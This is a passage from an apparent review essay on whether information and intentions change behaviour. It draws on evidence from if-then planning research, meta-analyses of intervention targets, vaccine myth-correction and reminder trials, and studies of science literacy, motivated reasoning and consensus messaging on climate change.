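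Nearly all this evidence is correlational, but the experiments in Webb and Sheeran's review are consistent with it. Changing intentions had more effect on behaviour when people had control over the action, and less when the action was habitual or the follow-up lasted longer than about 11 weeks.

People sometimes fail to act on their intentions simply because they forget. Sheeran and Webb mention a laboratory study in which, after a delay of five seconds, 8% of healthy young participants forgot to do what they had intended. When something else demanded their attention, 24% forgot.

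### If-then plans

Psychologists designed one remedy for this sort of lapse, the implementation intention, or if-then plan. It links a situation to an action, for example "If I have just brushed my teeth at night, then I will take my tablet." Someone with only an ordinary intention to take the tablets has to remember them and find a suitable moment. With the plan, brushing their teeth reminds them, and they have already decided when to act. The plan doesn't make anyone want to take the tablets, so it can help only people who already intend to.

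Planning made no clear difference in the interventions that McDermott and colleagues pooled, although on that reasoning it should have helped, since all of them had strengthened people's intentions. Interventions in which people planned when and where they would act had an effect on behaviour of 0.38, compared with 0.45 for those without such planning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence against if-then plans in particular, because the category included looser kinds of planning and the comparison was again between different interventions. But it gives no reason to think that adding a planning exercise will reliably close the gap between intention and behaviour.

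Yang and colleagues found evidence for a chain in which people with stronger intentions plan more, people who plan more monitor their behaviour more closely, and people who monitor it more closely exercise more. Monitoring and effort mattered most, and on their own accounted for about 13% of the link between intention and exercise. In earlier studies they cite, adding planning to the statistical model raised the share of behaviour it explained by 2 to 13 percentage points. All these results are correlational, and organised people may simply both plan and exercise. Sheeran and Webb report that tracking progress, for instance in a diary, makes people more likely to achieve what they intend, but few people track their energy use, their bank balance or what they eat. They call this "The Ostrich Problem" and think people avoid checking because they want to keep a good opinion of themselves.

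### Can intentions stand in for action?

In July 2025 two groups of researchers argued in *PNAS* about whether researchers can learn anything about action from a study of intentions. Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues had tested a range of interventions online with nearly 8,000 participants to see which would lead people to share climate news and petitions, and to take steps such as driving less, eating vegetarian meals, donating or volunteering. They measured what participants said they intended to do, and wrote in the paper's title that the interventions "motivate action".

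Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, objected that people often don't do what they say they will. In one study, 12.8% of the households that intended to take measures against heat stress did so. In a survey of almost 16,000 young people, 52% said they would take part in protests, but Dablander and colleagues, drawing on their own experience of protests, suggested that attendance was at least a thousand times smaller.

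Dablander and colleagues' deeper objection was to the ranking of the interventions. Becoming a vegetarian is much harder than ticking a box, so the message that works best when people tick boxes may not work best when they have to change their behaviour. The researchers said nobody had shown that effects on intentions go along with effects on behaviour.

Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Dablander et al*, answered that Webb and Sheeran had shown it. They also said they had chosen actions that people rated as easy, for which the gap should be smaller, whereas protesters may risk injury or prosecution. They corrected one of Dablander and colleagues' examples, a video that made people feel more able to act on climate change, after which only 2% did anything. The video had not raised intentions either, so it was not evidence of a gap. Finally, they argued that measuring real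 behaviour for every intervention would have cost too much, and that their study was a way to find the promising ones before paying for proper trials.

The correlation of 0.57 between effects on intentions and effects on behaviour is evidence for screening interventions by intentions. But it leaves about two-thirds of the variation in behavioural effects unexplained, so interventions can rank differently on behaviour than on intentions, especially those with similar effects on intentions. In McDermott and colleagues' review, for example, general information did best on intentions but had no advantage in behaviour. Screening by intentions can also throw out treatments that work. Webb and Sheeran's 15 experiments with no significant change in intentions would all have failed such a screen, yet their average effect on behaviour was larger than the one Rhodes and Dickau found for treatments that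 passed.

So a change in intentions is a reason to run a trial that measures behaviour. It doesn't justify a title about motivating action, even if the paper acknowledges in its limitations section, as this one did, that it hadn't measured action.

### Ranking the targets of intervention

If changing what people know and intend achieves so little, a campaign might do better to target something else. To identify better targets, Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, in *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (2024), collected meta-analyses of interventions in health, the environment, work and other fields. They grouped these by what the interventions tried to change and averaged the results in each group, leaving out any meta-analysis that had not ruled out extreme publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results.

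The table gives the mean odds ratio for each target. The "Share acting" columns convert these ratios into the percentage of people who would act, assuming 30% would have done so anyway.

| Individual target | Odds ratio | Share acting | Social or structural target | Odds ratio | Share acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.11 | 32% | Legal and administrative sanctions | 0.80 | 26% |
| General skills, such as self-control | 1.23 | 35% | Trustworthiness of institutions | 1.27 | 35% |
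| General attitudes | 1.35 | 37% | What others approve of | 1.53 | 40% |
| Beliefs | 1.43 | 38% | Monitors and reminders | 1.90 | 45% |
| Emotions | 1.60 | 41% | What others do | 2.20 | 49% |
| Skills for the specific behaviour | 1.99 | 46% | Material incentives | 2.47 | 51% |
| Attitudes to the specific behaviour | 2.09 | 47% | Social support | 2.53 | 52% |
| Habits | 2.65 | 53% | Access | 4.89 | 68% |

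Improving access means making an action easier or cheaper, for example by bringing vaccines closer to people's homes or making organ donation the default on a form. Albarracín and colleagues conclude that policymakers should help people get round obstacles, and that campaigns to increase knowledge are likely to disappoint policymakers. They also say that correlations would have misled anyone who used them to choose a target for intervention. In an earlier manuscript of the review, *A Review of Determinants of Behavior and their Efficacy as Targets* (2024), the average odds ratio for knowledge was 2.12 in correlational studies and 1.16 in interventions.

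Albarracín and colleagues exaggerate the differences when they write that an odds ratio of 2 makes a behaviour twice as likely. If 30% of people in the comparison group perform the behaviour, an odds ratio of 2 corresponds to 46% in the other group.

The categories also overlap, sometimes in ways that affect the result. The review lists taxes on pollution as a sanction, which puts them in the lowest-ranked social category. It classes taxes on alcohol as a way of reducing access, and their odds ratio of 5.92 helps put that category at the top. The published version lists if-then plans under training in specific skills, whereas the manuscript listed them under habits.

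A more serious overlap for the deficit model is that several of the successful categories consist largely of information. Students tend to overestimate how much their peers drink, and they drink less when someone tells them the true figure. A chart comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' is also information. In the review, both examples fall under "what others do", which averaged 2.20, while media messages about the benefits of an action fall under attitudes to that action, which averaged 2.09. The low score for knowledge therefore applies to general instruction about a subject, such as lessons on climate change, and not to all information.

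A critique on the blog Thinking About Behavior, which has the same title as the review, *Determinants of behavior and their efficacy as targets of behavioral change interventions*, argues that the averages mix unlike things. For instance, information may work better for a simple one-time act than for a daily habit, and a single average would hide the difference. The critique also faults the review for not grading the quality of the meta-analyses it used, and for giving sweeping advice to policymakers based on such evidence. Its criticism that the review neglects publication bias is less fair, given the exclusions.

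The complaint about averages is strong. The top score for habits draws on a treatment for people with tics, who learn to tense an opposing muscle when they feel a tic coming (d = 0.94), and on laboratory exercises that train people to resist food. The low score for knowledge comes partly from school-style teaching about climate change (d = 0.09). A patient who wants to be rid of a tic and a pupil in a climate lesson differ in so many ways that the gap between the scores can't be attributed to the difference between targeting habits and targeting knowledge. The access category is just as mixed. It combines the alcohol taxes with small business loans, which had no effect on women's control over household spending (d = −0.01). Albarracín and colleagues call for more trials that compare different targets directly, since existing trials rarely do so with the same people and the same behaviour.

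Comparing the published review with the manuscript gives some idea of which parts of the ranking are reliable. The average for institutional trustworthiness fell from 2.12 in the manuscript to 1.27 in print, sanctions from 1.24 to 0.80, and general skills from 1.56 to 1.23. These changes are large enough that the order in the middle of the table means little. In both versions, knowledge ranked lowest among the individual targets and habits ranked highest, while access ranked highest among the social targets.

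An intervention low in the table can still be worthwhile, because the table leaves out cost and reach. In a hypothetical example, if a text message with an odds ratio of 1.11 went to ten million people, 30% of whom would have acted anyway, about 220,000 more people would act. An access programme with the average effect for its category and the budget to serve 100,000 people would add about 38,000. The message would therefore add far more people, provided that its effect is real, which is hard to be sure of when averages are this close to 1. Albarracín and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.04 for information about vaccination. Sent to the same ten million people, that information would lead to about 80,000 more vaccinations, or none if the 0.04 is noise.

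## Vaccination campaigns

Vaccination is a convenient place to study the gap between belief and behaviour, because it usually takes only one or two visits and clinics record each dose. The gap can be wide. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine* (Liao, Cowling and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of adults in Hong Kong in January 2010, just before the swine flu vaccine was offered to the general public there. Of the 896 adults reached again two months later, 67 had said in January that they were likely or certain to be vaccinated, but only 7 of those 67 reported having had the vaccine.

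These people had several reasons to change their minds or put off vaccination. The epidemic had died down, the vaccine cost them HK$100–150, and the government left the decision to them. Local media had also just linked the vaccine to a stillbirth and a case of a rare nerve disorder, although health agencies presented convincing evidence against the link.

### Correcting myths about MMR and flu

Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, tested whether information could correct a false belief about side effects, the discredited claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) causes autism. In 2011 they surveyed 1,759 American parents about their attitudes to vaccines. In a second survey, usually about 12 days later, they randomly assigned each parent one of five texts. One presented the evidence against a link with autism, taken almost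 word for word from the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Three others promoted the vaccine by describing the diseases, telling a mother's story of her baby's stay in hospital with measles, or showing pictures of sick children. The fifth, given to the control group, was about feeding birds.

Parents who read the correction were less likely to agree that some vaccines cause autism in healthy children (odds ratio 0.55). But none of the texts made parents more willing to give MMR to a future child, and the correction made the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines less willing. In that group, 45% of those who read the correction said they would be very likely to give a future child MMR, compared with 70% of those who read about birds. The other parents showed no significant change, and most of them were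 already so willing that no message could have raised their intentions much.

Two of the messages about disease made parents more worried about the vaccine. In the same third of parents, the mother's story raised the share who thought serious side effects very likely from 7.7% to 13.8%, and the pictures raised the share who strongly agreed that vaccines cause autism from 8.9% to 12.6%. Perhaps thinking about a sick child made these parents more alert to danger in general, including from the vaccine.

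*Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2015) reports much the same pattern with a different myth. In an October 2012 survey of 1,000 American adults, 43% thought it at least somewhat accurate that the flu vaccine can give you the flu. A correction, again adapted from the CDC, reduced this belief from 70% to 51% among people who were very worried about vaccine side effects, and from 39% to 27% among everyone else. But the share of very worried people who said they were likely to get a flu shot fell from 46% to 27%. The correction had no significant effect on the others' intentions, and a message about the dangers of flu had no effect on either group.

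Nyhan and his colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which people who dislike vaccines accept that one of their objections is wrong, then think of others to defend their overall view, and end up more opposed than before. Neither experiment measured what participants were thinking, so this remains a guess. Nyhan and Reifler also suggest that a myth may express a general dislike of vaccines instead of causing it. A parent who distrusts vaccines may mention autism because it is the best-known objection. Refuting it would leave the distrust in place, which would explain why intentions did not rise, but not why they fell.

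The evidence for a fall in intention to vaccinate is also weaker than it looks from the percentages. About a quarter of the flu sample was very worried about side effects, or roughly 80 people in each of the three groups, so a drop from 46% to 27% is a difference of about 15 people. Both experiments also measured only intentions, not vaccinations, and the MMR question was about a hypothetical future child.

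Haglin (2017) repeated the flu experiment as part of a larger study, *The Limitations of the Backfire Effect*, and did not reproduce the backfire. In a separate study, *Misinformation lingers in memory*, Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017) found that common ways of correcting vaccine myths often strengthened belief in the myths and reduced intentions to vaccinate. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) repeated that study in *Correcting vaccine misinformation* and found that no correction left people with more misconceptions than the control group had, either immediately or after a delay.

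In an experiment reported in *The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination* (2021), an expert's statistics on the safety and effectiveness of the measles vaccine strengthened support for vaccination. This is evidence against the idea that such information generally lowers support, but it does not rule out a drop among the most sceptical people. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) now considers backfire effects on belief extremely rare.

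In the two Nyhan experiments, corrections reduced belief in vaccine myths, but intention to vaccinate also fell. This is different from a correction strengthening the belief it targets. The fall in intention is best treated as unconfirmed, but the experiments show that a correction can reduce belief in a myth without making people more willing to vaccinate.

### Risk messages and corrections across many trials

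Health agencies often try to promote a vaccine by warning people about the disease. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal* (Parsons, Newby and French, 2018) reviews randomised trials of such warnings in which people were deciding about their own vaccination. It covers 18 trials, mostly on flu and HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, and pools the results of the 16 that reported enough data.

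| Outcome | People | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk appraisal | 7,914 | 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.32 |
| Intention to vaccinate | 5,905 | 0.14 | −0.07 to 0.35 |
| Vaccination | 2,009 | 0.04 | −0.34 to 0.43 |

The warnings slightly increased people's sense that they might catch the disease, but did not make the disease seem more severe. Many of these messages therefore did little to change beliefs, whereas the corrections that Nyhan and his colleagues tested changed beliefs but not the intentions that were supposed to follow.

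Sheeran and colleagues found much larger effects for vaccination, 0.38 on intentions and 0.33 on behaviour, but they excluded warnings that had failed to raise risk appraisal. Parsons and colleagues included such warnings, so their result is a better guide to the effect of a new leaflet.

Even so, the interval for vaccination includes 0.33. Only five of the 18 studies had vaccination as their main outcome, and Parsons and colleagues rated 15 of the 18 at high risk of bias, often because the reports left out how the trial was run. In six studies, the comparison group also received information about the health consequences of the disease, which would hide some of the effect of a warning. Few of the trials tried to strengthen efficacy beliefs, and only three succeeded, so better warnings might have a larger effect.

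Correcting misinformation looks no more promising than providing information. Albarracín and colleagues cite an odds ratio of 1.04 for vaccination information, from a meta-analysis that was unpublished at the time. The same analysis found an odds ratio of 0.94 for correcting misinformation, which would lower the vaccinated share of a population from 50% to 48.5%. Albarracín and colleagues interpret both results as showing no increase, and 0.94 on its own is not evidence that corrections do harm.

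### Reminders, reserved doses and booking links

Some people who want a vaccine never get round to booking it. A text message can help them without changing their minds. Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, tested this in three linked trials with 314,824 patients of UCLA Health, a large Californian healthcare provider. All had completed a first course of COVID-19 vaccine and could get an updated booster. The researchers sent most of them one of 14 text messages, sent the rest nothing, and checked vaccination records four weeks later.

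Without a message, 12.4% of patients got the booster. The table gives the change in that share in percentage points.

| Comparison | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reminder, compared with no message | +1.13 | 0.83 to 1.43 |
| "Claim your dose" reminder with a link to one pharmacy chain, compared with no message | +1.93 | 1.36 to 2.50 |
| "Claim your dose" wording, compared with other reminders with links | +0.78 | 0.48 to 1.07 |
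| Link to one pharmacy chain, compared with a list of places | +0.51 | 0.02 to 1.01 |
| Suggestion to get a flu shot too, compared with a simple reminder | −0.25 | −0.83 to 0.34 |

On average, the reminders led to one extra booster for about every 88 people texted. The effect is small, but texts cost very little. The phrase "claim your dose" is meant to make people feel that a dose already belongs to them. The benefit of this wording is less certain than the benefit of sending a reminder at all, because the comparison with other reminders was exploratory and the messages differed in other ways.

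Saccardo and colleagues also tried adding facts to a simple reminder. Some texts explained how the new booster differed from earlier vaccines, who was eligible, or how often healthy adults develop severe or lasting symptoms. In an online experiment with 1,774 people, these facts raised intentions to get the booster by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Among the patients, the facts had no detectable effect beyond that of the simple reminder.

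Experts were no better than the online experiment at predicting which messages would work. When the researchers asked 40 people at behavioural science conferences which of three messages would work best, 85% chose one that suggested getting a flu shot at the same visit, but messages with that suggestion did no better than the simple reminder.

*Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Dai et al., 2021) reports a trial at UCLA Health in which text reminders increased first-dose vaccinations. Wording that made the dose feel like the patient's own increased them further, but adding a video with information about the vaccine did not lead to any further increase. Only about 10% of the people who booked a first dose failed to turn up, so the main obstacle was getting people to book.

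Reminders don't always work. In Rhode Island, Rabb and colleagues sent text messages to people who had not gotten vaccinated soon after the vaccine became available. As Kara-Yakoubian (2023) reported in *Nudges proved ineffective in a Rhode Island vaccination randomized controlled trial*, the earlier success did not carry over. Saccardo and colleagues suggest that the type of link may be part of the reason, since the Rhode Island messages linked to a general website listing many places to get vaccinated, while the first UCLA messages linked to a single place. But the link made a difference of only half a percentage point in their own trial, which is weak support for this explanation. They also mention that the two populations may have differed in hesitancy. This seems the more natural explanation, because reminders help people who want the vaccine, and many of those people in Rhode Island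 had presumably already gotten it.

Effects this small are also easy to miss. *A Rapid Systematic Review of Public Responses to Health Messages Encouraging Vaccination* lists a 2015 trial by Herrett and colleagues in which flu vaccine uptake averaged 52.4% in medical practices that sent text reminders and 50.7% in those that did not. The 1.7-point difference was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the average effect in California, where the sample was big enough to detect the smaller effect.

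Changing the default goes further than sending a reminder. If a clinic books an appointment for every patient, those who do nothing still have a time and a place, and only those who object have to act. Albarracín and colleagues ranked the access category, which includes defaults, highest, though they did not base the ranking on vaccination alone.

### Telling Czechs what their doctors thought

The best evidence that information alone can raise vaccination comes from a study in the Czech Republic, *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022). In February 2021, shortly before most people there could get a COVID-19 vaccine, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues surveyed 9,650 doctors through the national medical chamber, which every Czech doctor must join. Ninety per cent had been vaccinated or intended to be, and 89% trusted the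 approved vaccines. Only a quarter of the doctors contacted replied, but official figures later showed that 88% of Czech doctors got vaccinated, although no law required it.

The public underestimated how widely doctors agreed. When Bartoš and colleagues asked a representative sample of 2,101 adults to guess what share of doctors wanted the vaccine, the average guess was 57% and the most common was 50%. The researchers suspect that journalists contributed to this misperception by giving supporters and sceptics equal time.

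In March 2021 the researchers showed a randomly chosen half of these adults three charts of the doctors' answers and showed the other half nothing about the doctors. They then surveyed both groups regularly until the end of November and asked each time whether participants had been vaccinated.

From July, when every adult could get the vaccine, people who had seen the charts were about four percentage points more likely to be vaccinated (3.5 or 4.4 points, depending on which differences between the groups the researchers adjusted for). In the comparison group, 70–75% were vaccinated, so the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by about 13–16%. The gap lasted until November, and there was a similar gap in intentions to get a booster. The lower estimate has a confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 6.6 points, calculated from the reported p-value, so the true effect could be quite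 small.

People reported their own vaccinations, and those who had seen the charts might have felt some pressure to say they had been vaccinated. The researchers therefore had a different survey company ask the same people. Only two contradicted their earlier answers, one from each group. A check against official vaccination certificates also gave no sign that the people who had seen the charts were exaggerating.

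This is a success for the information deficit model, since people lacked a fact, researchers supplied it, and behaviour changed. But unlike the facts in most campaigns, this one was about what doctors believed, so people could use it without weighing evidence about the virus or the vaccine themselves. It was also one simple number, which Bartoš and colleagues think made it easy to remember and gave people less reason to look for more information. It corrected a large mistake that had been discouraging people from vaccinating, whereas the risk estimates in the Cambridgeshire diabetes trial had mostly reassured people. The charts also did not repeat myths about side effects. The effect seemed to come from people who had underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccine and from those who had not planned to get vaccinated, but the researchers treat these subgroup results as tentative.

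The change in beliefs about doctors may not explain the whole effect. The average guess of how many doctors wanted the vaccine had been more than 30 percentage points too low, but two weeks after seeing the charts, people's estimates were only six points higher than the comparison group's. That seems a small change to have raised vaccination by four points. People may have forgotten the number but kept the impression that doctors were in favour. The charts may also have worked partly as encouragement to get vaccinated, which the comparison group did not receive.

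Saccardo and colleagues tried to reproduce the Czech result in California with a text saying that UCLA Health's doctors strongly recommended the booster. The text raised uptake by 1.32 percentage points compared with no message, about as much as any reminder did. Adding the recommendation to a "claim your dose" reminder made almost no difference (0.09 points). This is a weak test of the Czech result, however, because the text didn't say how many doctors agreed and all the patients had accepted COVID-19 vaccines before.

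Other evidence on whether perceived agreement among medical scientists increases support for vaccination is mixed. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, a small American online experiment from 2015, found that a message about this agreement improved attitudes to vaccines and weakened belief in a link with autism. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception of scientific consensus and support for vaccination* reports studies run in December 2021. People who perceived more agreement among scientists supported vaccination more, but the studies found no evidence that the perception caused the support.

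Timing may account for some of this disagreement. By December 2021, most unvaccinated people in rich countries had had months to decide. In March of that year, only 9% of the Czech sample had been vaccinated, and many of the others had not yet been offered a dose. Once doses became available to every adult, the sample's vaccination rate rose to nearly 70% by July, whether or not people had seen the charts.

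## Climate change knowledge and support for climate policy

Unlike a vaccine, which protects the person who takes it, cutting a household's emissions does almost nothing to protect that household from climate change. Most protection has to come from governments and large numbers of people acting together. Studies of climate messages therefore tend to measure policy preferences, or the beliefs and worries that might lead to them, and few record what people do.

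About 72% of people in the United States and 85% worldwide already believe the climate is changing, although they disagree about the cause (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*).

### Science knowledge and political division

If the deficit model is right, people who know more science and are better with numbers should worry more about climate change. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested this with a representative sample of 1,540 American adults in January 2010.

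The participants answered eight questions on basic science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms (62% got this right). They also did 14 maths problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Only 12% worked out that the ball costs five cents. Kahan and colleagues combined the answers into a single score. They then asked participants to rate, from 0 to 10, how much risk climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity.

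People who knew more science were slightly less worried about climate change (a correlation of −0.05), and so were people who were better with numbers (−0.09). Both correlations are tiny, but the deficit model predicts positive ones.

Values mattered far more. Kahan and colleagues grouped people by worldview, using questions about equality and about how far government should interfere in people's lives. "Hierarchical individualists", who dislike both government interference and efforts to make society more equal, rated the risk at 3.2 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who hold the opposite views, rated it at 7.4. The average member of each group was an independent, so the groups are not the same as political parties, though the first leaned Republican and the second Democratic.

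Among egalitarian communitarians, people with higher scores were slightly more worried about climate change (a correlation of 0.08). Among hierarchical individualists, they were slightly less worried (−0.12). The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among the most knowledgeable people. The gap over nuclear power also widened with knowledge, although high scorers in both groups were less worried than low scorers.

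The "polarizing impact" in the study's title is smaller than the phrase suggests. According to the study's regression coefficients, the gap in worry between typical members of the two worldview groups was roughly 4.7 points among people who scored low on the quiz and 5.6 among those who scored high. Adding worldviews to the statistical model raised the share of variation in worry it explained from 1% to 30%, and letting the effect of knowledge differ between worldviews raised it only to 31%. The survey is good evidence that general science knowledge doesn't close the gap, but much weaker evidence that knowledge widens it, especially since the study didn't assign people to learn science. The quiz also contained no questions about the climate.

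*The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy*, a later study of views on immigration, compares a similar pattern to a funnel, with liberals and conservatives further apart at higher levels of education. But a wider gap doesn't mean that educated people are more often wrong. *Understanding factual belief polarization* cites surveys in which highly educated people were less likely than others to reject the scientific consensus on climate change, even though political ideology predicted their views best.

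### Group identity or prior beliefs?

Kahan and colleagues attributed the division to what people stand to lose by disagreeing with their friends. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change may find that colleagues start avoiding him, as may an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Neither of them can change the climate by holding a different opinion, so both are better off agreeing with their friends. People who are good with evidence are also good at finding reasons to do so. This form of motivated reasoning can be harmless for each person while leaving a whole society unable to agree on a danger. Kahan and colleagues called this explanation provisional and asked for experiments to test it.

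Bayes, Druckman and Molden (2026), in *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather*, review evidence for this kind of account. In a 2018 study by Pasek, 72% of strong Republicans recognised that scientists believed humans were causing climate change, but only 36% believed it themselves, so at least half of those who knew the scientists' view didn't share it. In an experiment by Druckman and colleagues, people judged the same argument about oil drilling weaker when it came from the other party.

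One of their examples fits Kahan's explanation less well. When a hurricane threatened Florida in 2017, residents of Republican-leaning precincts were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to follow the evacuation advisory than residents of Democratic-leaning precincts. There had been no such gap in earlier hurricanes. If people side with their group because being wrong does them no harm, the gap should disappear when ignoring an advisory could kill them.

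Another explanation is that people with different prior beliefs can disagree about the same evidence even when they reason without bias and have no motive to protect a group. Suppose Ann thinks it 90% likely that humans are warming the climate, and Bob thinks it 10% likely. Both read an article that says the warming is natural. Before reading it, each thinks there is a 50% chance that the writer is reliable, meaning always right, and a 50% chance that the writer is guessing. By the rules of probability, Ann should now think the writer is 17% likely to be reliable, while Bob should think 64%. Careful reasoners follow these rules more closely than careless ones, so careful people with different prior beliefs may differ more in which evidence they trust.

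Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) raised this objection in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. *Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023) tested it in two experiments. American participants read six real arguments, three for human-caused climate change and three against, and rated how much they agreed with each. Some had unlimited time. The others had 28 seconds for each argument and had to remember a pattern of dots while they read, which left them little capacity to think.

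Bago and colleagues found that extra thinking brought people's judgements of arguments about climate change closer to what they already believed. Republicans who accepted climate change became more critical of the arguments against it, and Republicans who denied it became more favourable to them. Once the researchers accounted for these prior beliefs, they found no sign that extra thinking pushed Republicans and Democrats further apart, as would be expected if people reasoned to defend their party. Extra thinking made no difference to how people rated the arguments for climate change, perhaps because those arguments were more familiar.

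These experiments don't rule out an influence of group identity. Republicans and Democrats still rated the arguments differently, however long they had to think. People's prior beliefs may also have come from their party or the news they watch. In experiments like these, people who honestly weigh evidence against what they know look much the same as people defending a belief they don't want to give up.

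### Do better reasoners show more bias?

Most of the replications are of a later experiment by Kahan's team, not the 2012 survey. In that experiment, people had to work out from an easily misread table of made-up results whether a gun control policy had succeeded. People who were good with numbers did better than others when the right answer suited their politics, but lost this advantage when it didn't.

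Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans, about twice the original number. They covered gun control and four other divisive topics, but not climate change. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, and most of this difference remained after the researchers accounted for prior beliefs. People who were good with numbers did better whether or not they liked the answer, and their skill didn't make the political bias worse.

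Stagnaro and colleagues list ten earlier attempts by other teams to replicate the original result. Six failed, three had mixed results, and one succeeded. The successful trial was an Australian study that used climate change as its topic, so climate could be an exception. On the other hand, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* describes a study in which people judged two fictitious pieces of climate research. Their attitudes biased their judgements, but people who were better with numbers were less biased on one measure, and the result for the other measure was inconclusive.

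The evidence for political bias is therefore stronger than the evidence that knowledge increases it. This matters for climate education, which would do harm if knowledge mainly helped people defend their existing views. Bago and colleagues suggest that accurate information could help over time if people are instead reasoning from mistaken beliefs. Encouraging people to think harder looks less promising, because in their experiments it moved deniers further from the scientific view.

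### Telling people that scientists agree

The gateway belief model, which Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested in a 2015 experiment, offers a way round the political division. Most people underestimate how much climate scientists agree. According to the model, telling them that 97% of climate scientists believe humans are causing climate change raises their estimate of that agreement. This makes them more likely to believe in human-caused climate change themselves and to worry about it, which increases their support for public action. Correcting people's view of what scientists think should threaten their identity less than directly challenging their own opinion.

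*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) cites two meta-analyses of earlier experiments, most of them American. Messages about the consensus raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree by about 0.56 standard deviations, but raised their own beliefs and worry by only 0.09 to 0.12. One of the meta-analyses, which also included other kinds of climate message, found no effect on support for public action.

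Some American studies reported that consensus messages increased support for climate policy, often through an indirect effect. Researchers calculate this effect by multiplying the message's effect on perceived agreement by the strength of each later link between perceived agreement and policy support. They assign the message randomly, but usually estimate the later links from correlations. People who already favour climate policy may be more willing to believe that scientists agree, which would make the links look stronger than they are. An indirect effect can therefore be statistically significant even when people who saw the message are no more supportive than those who didn't.

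In the 27-country test, researchers randomly assigned 10,527 people to read the 97% message, an updated version or a control text. The updated version added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. The table shows each message's effect compared with the control text.

| Outcome | 97% message (d) | 95% confidence interval | Updated message (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 | 0.47 |
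| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Belief that climate change is a crisis | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 | 0.02 |

The effect on perceived agreement is close to medium-sized, but only about a fifth of it carried through to the belief that humans are the main cause. If a fifth of that effect then carried through to policy support, the result would be 0.02, which is what the researchers found. The result is compatible with the gateway belief model, though the researchers didn't collect the data needed to test the whole chain. But it suggests that a single message is unlikely to build much support, since even the top of the confidence interval, 0.08, is a very small effect.

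The study may have underestimated the message's benefit because of its sample. The researchers recruited people online, about two-thirds of them had a university degree, and their average guess before the message was already that 85% of climate scientists agreed. People who start with lower estimates have more to learn. In the Czech vaccine study, the public had underestimated doctors' support for vaccination by more than 30 percentage points. Participants there also learned what doctors themselves were doing about the danger, whereas the 97% figure concerns only the cause of climate change, not whether a carbon tax is a good idea.

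The test is also evidence against the fear that such messages backfire on conservatives. Right-leaning people and people who distrusted climate scientists raised their estimates more than others did, mainly because they had started lower. Among people who started with the same estimate, however, those on the left tended to raise it more than those on the right. Some people may also resent the message. Bayes and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Republicans and independents who didn't believe in climate change felt manipulated by a consensus message.

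### Eleven interventions in 63 countries

Campaigns can also talk about things other than scientific agreement. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 interventions collected from experts. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data, reports that 59,508 eligible people in 63 countries took part between July 2022 and July 2023.

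The researchers measured participants' belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a task that got trees planted. The task is the closest of these measures to protective action because it required time and effort, not just a stated opinion.

Sinclair and colleagues summarise the effects as small and dependent on the audience and the outcome. None of the 11 interventions increased effort on the tree-planting task, and several reduced it, including some of those that worked best for getting people to share information.

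It isn't obvious why an intervention would put people off planting trees. Participants who had just completed a demanding exercise may have had less patience for another one, in which case the drop would be weak evidence of how they behave in daily life. But this explanation could show at most that the interventions did no harm, not that they worked.

Partly in response to these results, Sinclair and colleagues ran their own comparison of 17 strategies, which Dablander and colleagues criticised for measuring only intentions.

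### Extreme weather as a warning

Bayes and colleagues found little support for the idea that living through a flood or heatwave can persuade people whom scientists can't. Internet searches about climate change rise after unusual temperatures, but in a study of 46 countries the increase lasted only a few days. In the United States, people in Republican areas search for and discuss the subject less than people in Democratic areas, even after extreme weather.

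People also interpret the same weather differently. In a Pittsburgh survey, Democrats and other residents noticed similar changes in flood risk, but Democrats were more likely to blame climate change. After a hurricane in North Carolina, directly affected Republicans moved closer on average to Democrats in how threatening they considered climate change, but the most politically engaged Republicans became more sceptical.

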